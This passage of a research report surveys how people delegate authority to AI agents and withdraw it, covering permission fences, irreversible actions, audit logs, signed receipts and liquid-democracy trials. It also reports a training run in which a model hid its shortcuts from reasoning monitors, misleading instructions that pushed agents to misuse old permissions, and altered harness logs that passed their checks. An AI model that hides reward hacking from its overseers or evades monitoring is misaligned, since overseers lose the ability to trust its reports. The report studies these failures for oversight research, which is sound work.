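4. A separate program matches every message between services with a record of what the receiver did with it.

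The fourth step detects messages in transit. If P has just sent the payment and the bank hasn't received it yet, P and the bank can both correctly report empty queues while the money can still leave Ana's account.

Work can continue if it also has another source of authority. In VERA, C keeps its authority when T withdraws, because M also delegates to C. If C had already begun a task under T's authority, it must explicitly switch that task to M's authority in a single step. Otherwise, C could use M's general support to justify finishing T's work.

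The procedure has three possible answers. "Stopped" requires every fence to be in place and every task and message to have a known outcome. "Not stopped" requires evidence of an action still running or pending, such as a queued payment. If there is no such evidence but some information is missing, the answer is "cannot tell", no matter how long a reply has been missing.

A program has to give the third answer when the service is opaque. Suppose the hotel offers no way to list or block its holds, no reliable expiry time and no final receipt. It may have dropped Ana's room, or it may be about to turn the hold into a booking, and the evidence available outside the hotel is the same either way. No program could therefore choose correctly between "stopped" and "not stopped" every time. One dependable feature, such as a hold that is guaranteed to end at midnight, could resolve the doubt.

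The evidence for the method consists of mathematical proofs and 17 prepared cases on local software. An action scheduled earlier still took effect in both cases that relied on cancellation alone, and also when the server recorded the withdrawal but the service had no fence. With a fence, the service refused the same action. No real bank, hotel or cloud service took part, so the tests don't show how many would supply the necessary receipts. A payment accepted before the fence remains valid, so even "stopped" doesn't mean that Ana gets her money back.

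### Permissions that outlive their purpose

People who delegate to an agent could have fewer permissions to withdraw if each one ended when the agent no longer needed it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that need a file for one step but keep access to it for the whole task. A system called PORTICO instead grants temporary access through a handle that the agent must use for each operation. When the step ends, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's list of tools and refuses any attempt to reuse it.

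A trusted event, such as a test PORTICO itself ran or a decision by an authenticated person, must mark the end of the step. The agent's own statement that it has finished doesn't count. For example, T's permission to read Ana's free times could end once the airline and the hotel confirm the dates.

To isolate the effect of withdrawing permissions, the study compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent later tried to use the old permission, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases, a language model received a misleading instruction to use an old permission to change files, alter a project's history or send data out. All six unwanted actions succeeded in the version without withdrawal, and none succeeded in PORTICO.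 These tests confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't estimate how often agents misuse old permissions.

Agents completed fewer runs with PORTICO. On one set of coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. But the fixed list let agents stray outside the task in about 8% of runs, while PORTICO never did. In another test, on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions stayed open. Some permissions closed too early, and some agents didn't ask for new ones.

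Ending a permission also doesn't stop a call that has passed its check but not yet taken effect. To stop such a call, PORTICO would have to check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect, as commit-time authorisation requires. The tests processed one request at a time, so this situation never arose.

### Effects that cannot be undone

Once an action has taken effect, Ana can only try to reverse it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. A complete record of that state must exist, whoever acted must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An email fails the third condition as soon as an outsider reads it, even if M can delete it afterwards.

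Researchers sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes, ranging from tools that change nothing to tools whose effects nobody can reliably undo. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 fell into the most severe class. The ratings are drafts, and they are hard to agree on. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 73 of the 148 new ratings differed from the draft, and 67 of those were more severe.

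When an agent cannot restore the original state exactly, it can sometimes compensate, for example by cancelling a hotel booking and paying a fee. Database designers call a series of steps with such remedies a *saga*. If a later step fails, the system runs the remedies for the earlier ones in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) applies this idea in advance, working out the recovery steps so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. Such methods are still rare. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

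Undoing an agent's action can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased whatever a colleague had added since the agent's edit. A more careful method kept both people's changes when they affected separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. Users may also expect an "undo" button to reverse more than it can, so *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes marking on screen the steps that the system can't reverse.

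It is often safer to delay the irreversible step. M can save a message to the hotel as a draft, and P can hold a payment for a fixed period. The hold works only if it lasts longer than the time between something going wrong and the withdrawal taking effect. If that time is 30 minutes, as in the earlier example of Ana and T, a 10-minute hold is too short, but a 45-minute hold leaves 15 minutes to spare.

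*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a case on a blockchain, where time is measured in blocks, the batches in which the network records transactions. An agent submits a $50,000 trade that must wait 64 blocks, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. If the owner revokes the agent's authority after 5 blocks, the revocation becomes final at about block 25 and the trade fails. If the owner revokes it after 50 blocks, the revocation becomes final at about block 70, so the trade could go through first.

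The system also needs a rule for when nobody responds. *AESP* (2026), a design for payments by agents, sends actions that break a policy to a person for review and, by default, rejects them if nobody responds within 30 minutes. *Right to History* (2026) also treats silence as a refusal. When someone approves a held action, the *Right to History* design checks the agent's authority again, which may have changed during the wait.

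One drawback of this caution is frequent requests for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied a policy requiring approval before any hard-to-reverse action to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks. It would have produced 1,904 requests, about 1.6 per run. Saving copies of files in advance, so that the agent could change them without asking, would have avoided only one of those requests.

Waiting can also cause a booking to fail, because the hotel's hold on the room and the bank's hold on the money expire independently. Nobody can make the two holds expire at exactly the same moment, so *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) sets a deadline before either hold expires, after which the seller may no longer issue the booking. If a payment can take 20 minutes to become final and the earlier of the two holds ends at midnight, the hotel must confirm before 23:40. A seller whose holds last less than 20 minutes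 can't use this method.

For Ana's trip, T could search and place free holds immediately but would wait 45 minutes before making a payment. A refundable room would give her longer to change her mind but might cost more. If an airline guaranteed a fare for only 15 minutes, she would have to approve the payment early or risk losing the fare.

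## What the delegator can see and check afterwards

Ana can override a vote or dispute a payment only if she finds out what her delegates did in her name. Hardt and Lopes, who designed Google Votes, proposed this rule: "If I give you my vote, I can see what you do with it." It covers every vote cast on a member's behalf, even one that has passed through several delegates.

### A line of sight for every delegation

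Hardt and Lopes express the rule as a graph. Each delegation is an arrow from a delegator to a delegate. For every such arrow, another must run back the other way, to let the delegator see the delegate's votes. These lines of sight form chains just as delegations do:

a must be able to see b's votes in category k at time t if a chain of delegations in k leads from a to b at t.

On transport issues, Dan delegates to Ana, Ana to Ben, and Ben to Cleo, so Dan, Ana and Ben must all be able to see how Cleo votes.

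What a delegator can see can be limited to what she delegated. If Ana delegates her transport vote to Ben, that doesn't entitle her to see how he votes on schools, or how he voted on transport before she chose him. Delegates also don't get to see who delegated to them, so Cleo may hold Dan's vote without knowing that he exists.

Hardt and Lopes give three policies that satisfy the rule:

- Everyone in the group can see all votes. Google Votes worked this way.
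- Votes start out private, and nobody can delegate to a private voter. Members who want delegations declare themselves "politicians", which opens their voting record to the public and allows others to delegate to them.
- Votes start out private, and a delegate must accept each delegation. Accepting one also lets the delegator see the delegate's votes.

The first policy makes it easiest to compare possible delegates, but people may vote less honestly when colleagues can see their votes. The second protects members who vote only for themselves. The third keeps the most hidden, but when delegations form a chain, it can show a delegate's votes to people she didn't accept. If Cleo accepts Ben's delegation, for example, Ana and Dan must also be able to see her votes. None of the policies requires showing how many delegations each person holds, and showing this may draw still more delegations to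 popular members.

Google Votes also gave each employee a page that listed the votes others had cast for them. When Ben voted on Ana's behalf, the software sent her a message. If she disagreed with him, she could override him by voting directly before the issue closed, or remove the delegation altogether.

Before Ben submitted his vote, the software warned him that it would notify everyone who had delegated to him. He could instead cast a "personal vote", which declined all the delegations and counted only once. The software didn't notify anyone about personal votes, so Ana might not have learned in time that Ben had left her vote unused.

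### The privacy dispute in the Pirate Party

Google's employees risked little by voting openly, since more than four fifths of their votes were about food. Members of the German Pirate Party, by contrast, were voting on politics, and their software, LiquidFeedback, showed every vote and delegation to all participants so anyone could check the result.

Deseriis reports in *Is Liquid Democracy Compatible with Representative Democracy?* (2022) that many members wanted to take part anonymously. They feared that the software would build up a database of political opinions, which party leaders or government agencies could use to profile them. This objection mattered especially because the party had campaigned for protection from government surveillance.

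The other side argued that a member who casts other people's votes must be accountable for how they cast them. Full anonymity would also have made delegation almost impossible, because few people would hand their vote to a stranger.

The party settled on pseudonyms. Each member received an invitation code at the email address in the party register and used it once to open an account under any username they chose. The code stopped people from opening several accounts, and the username had no link to the register. But a delegator who knew only the username could hardly hold the person behind it to account.

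Marina Weisband, the party's political director in 2011 and 2012, told Deseriis that members were both politicians, who owe the public transparency, and civilians, who need protection. Martin Haase, who held the most delegations at federal level, likewise said that the same person is sometimes a member of parliament and sometimes an ordinary citizen. According to Weisband, the party never resolved this conflict.

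Ford had argued that people should be able to choose between voting privately and acting publicly as delegates, which resembles the "politician" policy. This would have met the privacy objection for members who held no delegations, but it would not have replaced the open count, because participants could not have checked the private ballots themselves. LiquidFeedback published much of its data so that participants could verify the count, and this data went beyond what delegators needed to see.

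### The same rule for AI agents

No source applies the Google Votes rule to agents, but it carries over fairly directly. If Ana gives T authority, she should be able to see what T and every later agent in the chain do with it. She should see P's payments for her trip but not its payments for other customers.

P has no equivalent of Ben's interest in a secret ballot. The privacy at stake is mostly Ana's, because a full record of T's work also shows where she travels and whom she meets. Other people appear in it too, such as anyone who wrote to her or shares a meeting with her.

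Timing is a bigger difference. Ana could override Ben until the issue closed, but a message that P has paid a hotel usually arrives after the payment has gone through. Holding payments for 45 minutes, as in the earlier example, would give her a similar chance to stop them.

Many services can't yet distinguish Ana's actions from her agent's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that they often log an agent's call as if the user had made it. A token that names both Ana and P solves that problem for a single call.

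Surapani and colleagues describe a wider "attribution gap", in which a call carries a valid credential but nobody can trace it to a task that a human authorised. They consider these calls more dangerous than calls without a credential, because the calls look legitimate. Chains make the gap more likely. The relevant entries may be spread across several companies' logs, in different formats. T may summarise Ana's instructions and leave out a limit before P sees them. By the time Ana asks, one of the companies may also have deleted its entries.

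### What one entry has to contain

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, lists the fields that a record of an action must have. Applied to P's payment for the hotel in Lisbon, they could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Ana | Authorisation server |
| Chain | Ana to T, T to P | Authorisation server |
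| Scope | Lisbon grant: pay for bookings made under it, up to 2,000 euros in total, until 31 January | Authorisation server |
| Action | Pay 780 euros to the hotel for booking 4471 from Ana's stored card | Bank |
| Approval | Ana logged in and approved the grant on 10 January at 18:40 | Authorisation server |
| Decision | Allowed: payee and amount match an unpaid booking, and the total is now 1,930 euros | Program that checks payments |
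| Result | Payment accepted | Bank |
| Time | 14 January, 10:02:15 | Bank |

The entry also needs an identifier that the hotel, the bank and T's developer all attach to their own records of this booking. Otherwise Ana would have to match the records by amount and time. The specification requires a signature as well, and a similar record for every action the system refuses.

Logs need to record the exact values of each action. A current draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force lists minimum fields for agents' logs. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that these fields include the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. An entry could therefore have every listed field and still record the action only as "P made a payment", which wouldn't let Ana tell whether the money had gone to the hotel or to a thief.

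*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes ways to measure the quality of a set of records, including the share of relevant actions that are recorded and the share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility. If P makes ten payments for Ana and the records contain the full chain for eight, the second measure is 80%.

### Logging an action and proving that someone authorised it

A perfectly accurate log can show that P paid the hotel without showing that Ana allowed it. Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented law-office case. A firm states that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. Its written policy requires an approval, stored at the authorisation server before the email goes out, that names the recipient and the attachment. An auditor looks at four emails:

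| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | The agent's log, the authorisation server and the mail gateway agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server holds an earlier approval | Followed the policy |
| Second | Someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete records hold no approval | Broke the policy |
| Third | No approval appears, but the server has lost its records for that hour | Undecidable |
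| Fourth | The gateway delivered the email, but the agent's signed log doesn't contain it | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

The second email alone disproves the firm's statement. Proving the statement is harder, because the auditor would need evidence that no unapproved email is missing from the records. Zhao shows why the agent's own log can't provide that evidence. A month in which a person approved every email could produce the same log as a month in which the agent also sent an unapproved email and didn't record it. An auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict on both months, so the auditor can't reliably confirm the statement.

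In the same way, a click on "OK" in T's chat window is weak evidence that Ana approved a payment. T's own software records the click, and an attacker who controls that software can create the record without a click. If Ana approves the payment at the authorisation server, her approval leaves a record that T can't write. One approval can cover several payments. Zhao suggests approving a limited batch, partly because people who must confirm every action may start to accept whatever the machine proposes.

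### Signed receipts

A digital signature lets others check who issued a record and whether anyone has changed it since. The credential that South and colleagues propose is a signed record of the delegation. Payment systems have begun to use similar records. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate that contains a *hash* of the transaction, a short code computed from its contents. If Ana's mandate covers 780 euros for the hotel and P tries to pay 870, the hash of P's transaction won't match the one in the mandate.

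The mandate proves what Ana allowed. She also needs proof of what happened, and that proof is worth more if it comes from someone other than the agent. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, therefore proposes that the service receiving a request should sign the receipt. In this design, called Sello, P's payment would work as follows:

1. P's token contains Ana's public encryption key. The token issuer has signed the token, so P can't substitute another key.
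2. P presents the token to the bank, which makes the payment.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, whether it succeeded, and hashes of the request and the answer. It encrypts the receipt so that only Ana can read it, and signs it.
4. The bank publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log to which anyone can add but from which nobody can delete unnoticed.
5. Ana finds the receipt through a reference derived from the token, checks the signature and decrypts it.

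T and P hold none of the keys, so neither can forge a receipt. In most of the competing designs that Figuera reviews, the company that runs the agent signs the receipts.

Encryption avoids much of the Pirate Party's dilemma, because outsiders can check that a receipt exists without reading it. But the unencrypted part of each receipt identifies the token and the service, so an observer could see that the same token went to a hotel and then to a bank.

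The receipt gives Ana only a hash of the payment request, so she needs a copy of the request to confirm the payee and the amount. If she loses her private key, she can no longer read her past receipts. A dishonest bank could sign a false receipt. The main obstacle is that services have to choose to issue receipts, and Figuera concedes that none currently has a reason to.

### Logs that reveal changes

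In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry includes a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code:

cₙ = H(entryₙ, cₙ₋₁).

Later altering or removing an entry breaks the chain at that point. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a version that also uses a secret key. The checks detected all 500 tampering attempts on logs of ten entries, with 100 attempts at each of five kinds of tampering, including deleting, reordering and forging entries.

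The test assumed that the attacker didn't have the key, but the company that runs T would have it and could rewrite the whole chain unless somebody else had kept a copy of a recent code. Even with that copy, the chain protects only what the company originally entered.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a chained log to the coding agent aider's *harness*, the program that runs the model and records what it does. They then made the harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

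Ordinary faults also leave gaps in the record. SWE-agent, another coding program, refused any reply from the model that contained several tool calls, and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although every record looked complete. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

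Muruaga's system closes part of this gap by writing an entry before it allows an action, so no action can pass through it unrecorded. But the entry can't include the action's result, and actions that bypass the system leave no entry.

To remedy this, Dai and colleagues use a separate program to keep a second record outside the harness. It logs every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness starts and every file it changes. Another program then compares the two records, classing anything missing from the harness's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention or a change. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

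The second record can also fail to reveal a false result. If the harness gives the model the same false test result that it writes in its log, the messages are all consistent. In 11 runs of this kind, only the log of processes revealed the problem, because it showed that the test had failed. The experiments involved coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for days.

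Ana can check T's log against the records that her bank and the hotel already keep. The log is incomplete if it lacks a payment that appears on her bank statement, and wrong if it shows a booking that the hotel has no record of.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act contains the most specific legal duty in these sources. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 cover keeping the resulting logs. None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates apply to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on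 high-risk systems, which include all three articles.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An agent that books holidays probably isn't high-risk, so the Act may never require a log of Ana's trip. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered from the first date. Even then, as Zhao notes, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may supply some of this detail, but the international and European standards on AI logging were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

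Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limitations and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. A log full of their confirmations is not evidence that they can do either.

### What the records leave out

A record of Ana's approval doesn't show whether she understood what she was approving, or why T chose one hotel over another. To explain the choice, a developer might save the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging this text, including the plans an agent rejected.

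An agent's written reasoning can leave out what the delegator most needs to know. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. When a penalty applied to the model's reasoning, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent there, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The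 percentages come from one small run that was not part of any released model, so they may not hold elsewhere.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects this because better models can do more without writing their reasoning down and can better control what they write. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are already weakening. Saved reasoning can still offer clues about T's choice of hotel, but the payment and the booking are firmer evidence.

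### Who reads the records

At ten actions a minute, T would produce 600 entries an hour. Few customers would read them, and careful reading has limits of its own. Dai and colleagues gave 115 records of coding runs, each with one careful alteration, to three language models and to human volunteers, along with the unaltered originals. Readers saw one record at a time and judged whether someone had altered it. For the human results, the researchers took the majority view of three people:

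| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Originals judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations only because it suspected so many records, including two in five of the originals.

With the same records, the models identified what had gone wrong in 74 to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the finished code. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words. If Ana asked a language model to summarise T's log, it might therefore present T's own statements as established facts.

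Giving the models the second record as well hardly changed how often they identified the fault. A program that compared the two records produced the large improvement in detecting alterations. This is the best evidence in these studies about what helps a reader, and it supports checking the records automatically before anyone reads them.

Evidence on summaries and alerts for ordinary users is much thinner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build screens where users can inspect what an agent did for them, and that companies set up alerts based on their logs. Hardt and Lopes considered letting voters request messages only for certain categories, such as every vote cast for them on "purchasing". Neither work measures whether these features help users catch more mistakes.

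For Ana's trip, a program could compare the bank's and hotel's records with T's log and with her grant. It could alert her to any payment without a matching approval, and to any entry that appears in T's log but not in the bank's or hotel's records, or the reverse. It could put everything else in a short weekly summary, which it should build from the bank's and hotel's records, not from T's account of its own work.

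## Whether people delegate, watch and withdraw in practice

A program can alert Ana to a suspicious payment, but she still has to read the alert and act on it. Revocable delegation protects only people who notice a problem and respond. Trials of liquid democracy offer some evidence of how often people do this, and the makers of coding agents have begun to publish much more.

### How many people delegate

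Between March 2012 and February 2015, about 15,000 Google employees cast more than 87,000 votes in Google Votes. Hardt and Lopes report that delegates cast 3.6% of these on someone else's behalf. They consider this share small but significant because delegated voting was new to almost all users. The software promoted delegation by displaying "Increase your voting power" after each vote and by helping employees advertise themselves as delegates. Employees sent 486 such advertisements, and 355 delegations were in force at the end.

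Most of the votes came from a single event in September 2013, when nearly 4,600 employees cast over 62,000 votes on snacks for Google's kitchens after a food fair with 202 products in 25 categories. One employee advertised his knowledge of vegan food and received 14 delegations. Delegates cast 4.7% of the votes at this event, which implies they cast only about 1% of the other votes. Google began with food because mistakes there would do little harm, so the trial is a poor guide to how people delegate when more is at stake.

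Members of DAOs vote on decisions that involve real money. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, Hall summarises his and Sho Miyazaki's study of 18 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain. The study covers more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals from 2021 to 2023. Members had delegated only about 17% of the voting power, and delegates voted on 33% of proposals on average.

Someone who delegates so that their vote is still cast may therefore end up with a delegate who doesn't vote. The average probably overstates the problem, because it gives a delegate with one small supporter the same weight as a delegate with thousands, and active delegates tended to receive more votes.

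Delegation drew in few people who had been inactive. Members who had voted before were more likely to delegate than those who hadn't, and small to medium holders delegated more than large ones. Hall concludes that delegation currently works mainly as an extra option for people who already take part.

Participation rose when DAOs built *delegation hubs*, websites where members can compare delegates and choose one. Hall and Miyazaki estimated the effect by comparing the change in DAOs that built a hub with the change over the same period in those that hadn't. Both delegation and voting increased significantly, although Hall doesn't say by how much in his summary. A DAO that builds a hub may also be trying other ways to raise participation, and the comparison can't fully separate their effects from the hub's. Hall advises the research team of a16z crypto, the investment firm that published his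 summary.

He recommends that hubs not rank delegates by the number of votes they hold. Messias and Ide (2025) point out in *Fairness in Token Delegation* that Tally, a website that several large DAOs use, ranks them this way by default. They argue that the ranking makes popular delegates even more popular, which is plausible, but they didn't test another layout.

Messias and Ide also reconstructed the delegations in five blockchain projects. Many were from token holders to themselves. Under the standard code for such tokens, a holder has to name a delegate before the tokens count as votes, so holders who want to vote directly name themselves.

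| Project | Delegations | To oneself | To someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | 49,635 | 92% | 8% |
| Compound | 15,052 | 83% | 17% |
| Aave | 6,259 | 77% | 23% |
| Nouns | 964 | 64% | 36% |
| ENS | 114,467 | 29% | 71% |

These shares count accounts, not tokens, and one person can have several accounts. Delegated voting power was most concentrated in ENS, where most accounts did choose someone else. A single delegate there held at least half of it, while reaching half took 13 delegates in Compound and 16 in Uniswap.

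### How often people withdraw

Most studies of liquid democracy don't count withdrawals. Hardt and Lopes give the number of delegations in force at the end of the trial, but not how many employees had removed one or overridden a delegate. Messias and Ide count every time an account changed its delegate, including the first time it named one. In ENS, 119,781 such changes produced a network of 114,467 delegations, so the great majority of the changes must have been first choices rather than changes of mind.

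*Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?* (Fan, Shu and Xie, 2025) counts delegations and withdrawals at MakerDAO, which makes loans in its own cryptocurrency. Over two years from October 2021, its members made or enlarged delegations 666 times and fully or partly withdrew them 483 times, about seven withdrawals for every ten additions.

Some of these withdrawals had nothing to do with dissatisfaction. A delegate's contract expired after a year, so following a trusted delegate to a new contract could appear in the data as one withdrawal and one new delegation. Delegating also locked a member's tokens, so members had to withdraw them before selling.

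Fan and colleagues then tested whether members reacted to how their delegates voted. They called a vote correct if it supported a proposal that raised the value of MakerDAO's tokens or opposed one that lowered it. They measured each proposal's effect by the change in the token's price on the day the outcome became clear, adjusted for movements in the whole cryptocurrency market. Delegates who voted correctly more often attracted more tokens over the next 30 days. A one-standard-deviation rise in correctness went with an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth in delegated tokens, compared with average growth of about 2%.

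Members therefore seem to have paid some attention, but the reward for a delegate was small. MakerDAO paid delegates who disclosed their identity according to this formula:

monthly pay = 12,000 dollars × √(tokens held / 10,000) × M,

with a maximum of 12,000 dollars. M is 1 for delegates who vote and explain their votes at least 90% of the time, and 0 for those who fall below 75% on either. A reliable delegate with the average 4,598 tokens would earn about 8,100 dollars a month. Fan and colleagues estimate that better votes would add about 236 dollars, or 3%. Missing more than a quarter of the votes would cost the delegate everything, so the formula rewarded turnout much more strongly than good judgement.

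The measure of correctness is also doubtful, because a token's price can move on a given day for many reasons. By this measure, delegates voted correctly only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. The average delegate had about four supporters, so the members who reacted may have been a few large investors with good reason to watch closely. Someone like Ana, who has one vote among thousands, may not behave the same way.

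### When people delegate too much

*Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) compares delegation with two simpler methods, one in which everyone votes and one in which those who feel unsure abstain. People rarely delegated in Google Votes, but in these experiments they delegated too often, and their groups made worse decisions.

In one experiment, 150 people, mostly students, guessed which of two boxes held a prize. Each received a private hint and learned how likely it was to be right. Groups of 15 had three known experts, and groups of five had one. Experts' hints were right 70% of the time, and other members' hints were right between 50% and 70% of the time. In some rounds, non-experts could either vote or delegate their vote to an expert chosen at random by the computer. In other rounds, they could abstain instead of delegating.

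In theory, groups gain little even from using delegation perfectly, because it discards weaker hints that would still have helped. The table shows how often each group should choose the right box:

| Method | Group of 5 | Group of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Delegation, used as well as possible | about 73% | about 84% |
| Abstention, used as well as possible | 72.4% | 84.9% |
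| All non-experts abstain | 70.0% | 78.4% |

In a group of 15, delegation works best when only people whose hints are less than about 53% reliable delegate. On average, participants delegated when their hints were up to about 61% reliable. They delegated two to three times as often as they should have, but abstained about as often as the theory recommends.

In groups of 15, delegation led to correct decisions 2.7% less often than if everyone had voted. The loss was larger in groups of five, partly because the experts' hints there were, by chance, right only 66.7% of the time. The researchers had to infer how delegators would have voted from the hints they received. They also resampled the participants 100,000 times and compared the two methods on decisions where they disagreed. Universal voting did better in 85% of these simulations for groups of five and in 67% for groups of 15, so the evidence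 for the larger groups is fairly weak.

The other experiment removed the exact probabilities and gave 550 people recruited online one second to judge whether some of the dots on a screen were moving left or right. The experts were the 20% of each group who scored best over the previous 40 tasks. Universal voting again did best, beating delegation in 87% of simulations for groups of five, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for a group of 125.

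Participants judged their own accuracy well but overrated the experts. On the easier version of the task, they thought the experts were right 71% of the time, but the true figure was 63%. On the harder version, the figures were 70% and 59%. Mooers and colleagues suggest that participants forgot the role of luck. Whoever scores best in a group has probably been lucky as well as skilful, and will tend to do worse next time. Ana could make the same mistake if she chose Ben after a run of good votes.

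The researchers also think that people compare themselves only with the expert and forget that others are delegating too. A hint that is right 55% of the time looks poor beside one that is right 70% of the time, but it helps the group when most people have already delegated. Consistent with this explanation, participants delegated about as often in groups of five as in groups of 15.

Differences in design could explain why Berinsky and colleagues' experiments favoured delegation. Their participants could choose any colleague, which usually spread the votes out, whereas Mooers and colleagues sent every delegated vote to a few official experts. In the box experiment, even the worst hint was no worse than a coin toss, so every vote was at least harmless. On quiz questions, people can be wrong more often than right, and it helps if those people delegate.

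The findings also depend on what researchers measure. In the earlier example of 1,001 members, delegating to Cleo raises the expected share of correct votes from about 60% to 80% but makes the group less likely to reach a correct decision. Mooers and colleagues criticise a 2022 report of quiz experiments by Revel (one of Berinsky's co-authors) and others for measuring the share of correct votes and for having too few data points.

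The two sets of results are compatible if delegation helps when it is spread across many people and does harm when it all goes to a few. None of these experiments tested withdrawal, because participants made a new choice for each task.

### What users do with permission prompts

Delegation is much more common among users of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

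Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Some users may simply have wanted a different approach, but the gap suggests that people think harder about one readable proposal than about each of several hundred commands.

Many users also let the agent act without asking for approval. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

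People grant more freedom as they gain experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic study. The figure was more than 40% for people who had used Claude Code at least 750 times, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of that study. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

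This fits a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. It may also reflect which users stay, since people who reach 750 sessions are probably more skilled and more satisfied than those who give up after ten. An interruption stops an action only if the user is watching at the time. A programmer at a screen can interrupt, but Ana can't if T books her hotel while she is asleep.

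*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners watched an agent more or less closely depending on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, the time they had and how tired they were. They also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

Even an attentive user couldn't properly assess some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that human review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the file contains. These reports can't show how often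 automatic approval goes wrong, because people don't report the sessions in which it goes well.

### Whether reviewers catch a dangerous request

Anthropic tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

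The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they worked in a test environment and had none of their own files to lose, so the overall figure may be too low for people working on their own projects. The test environment does less to explain the decline during a session, although the testers who saw 50 requests may have differed in other ways from those who saw the dangerous command early.

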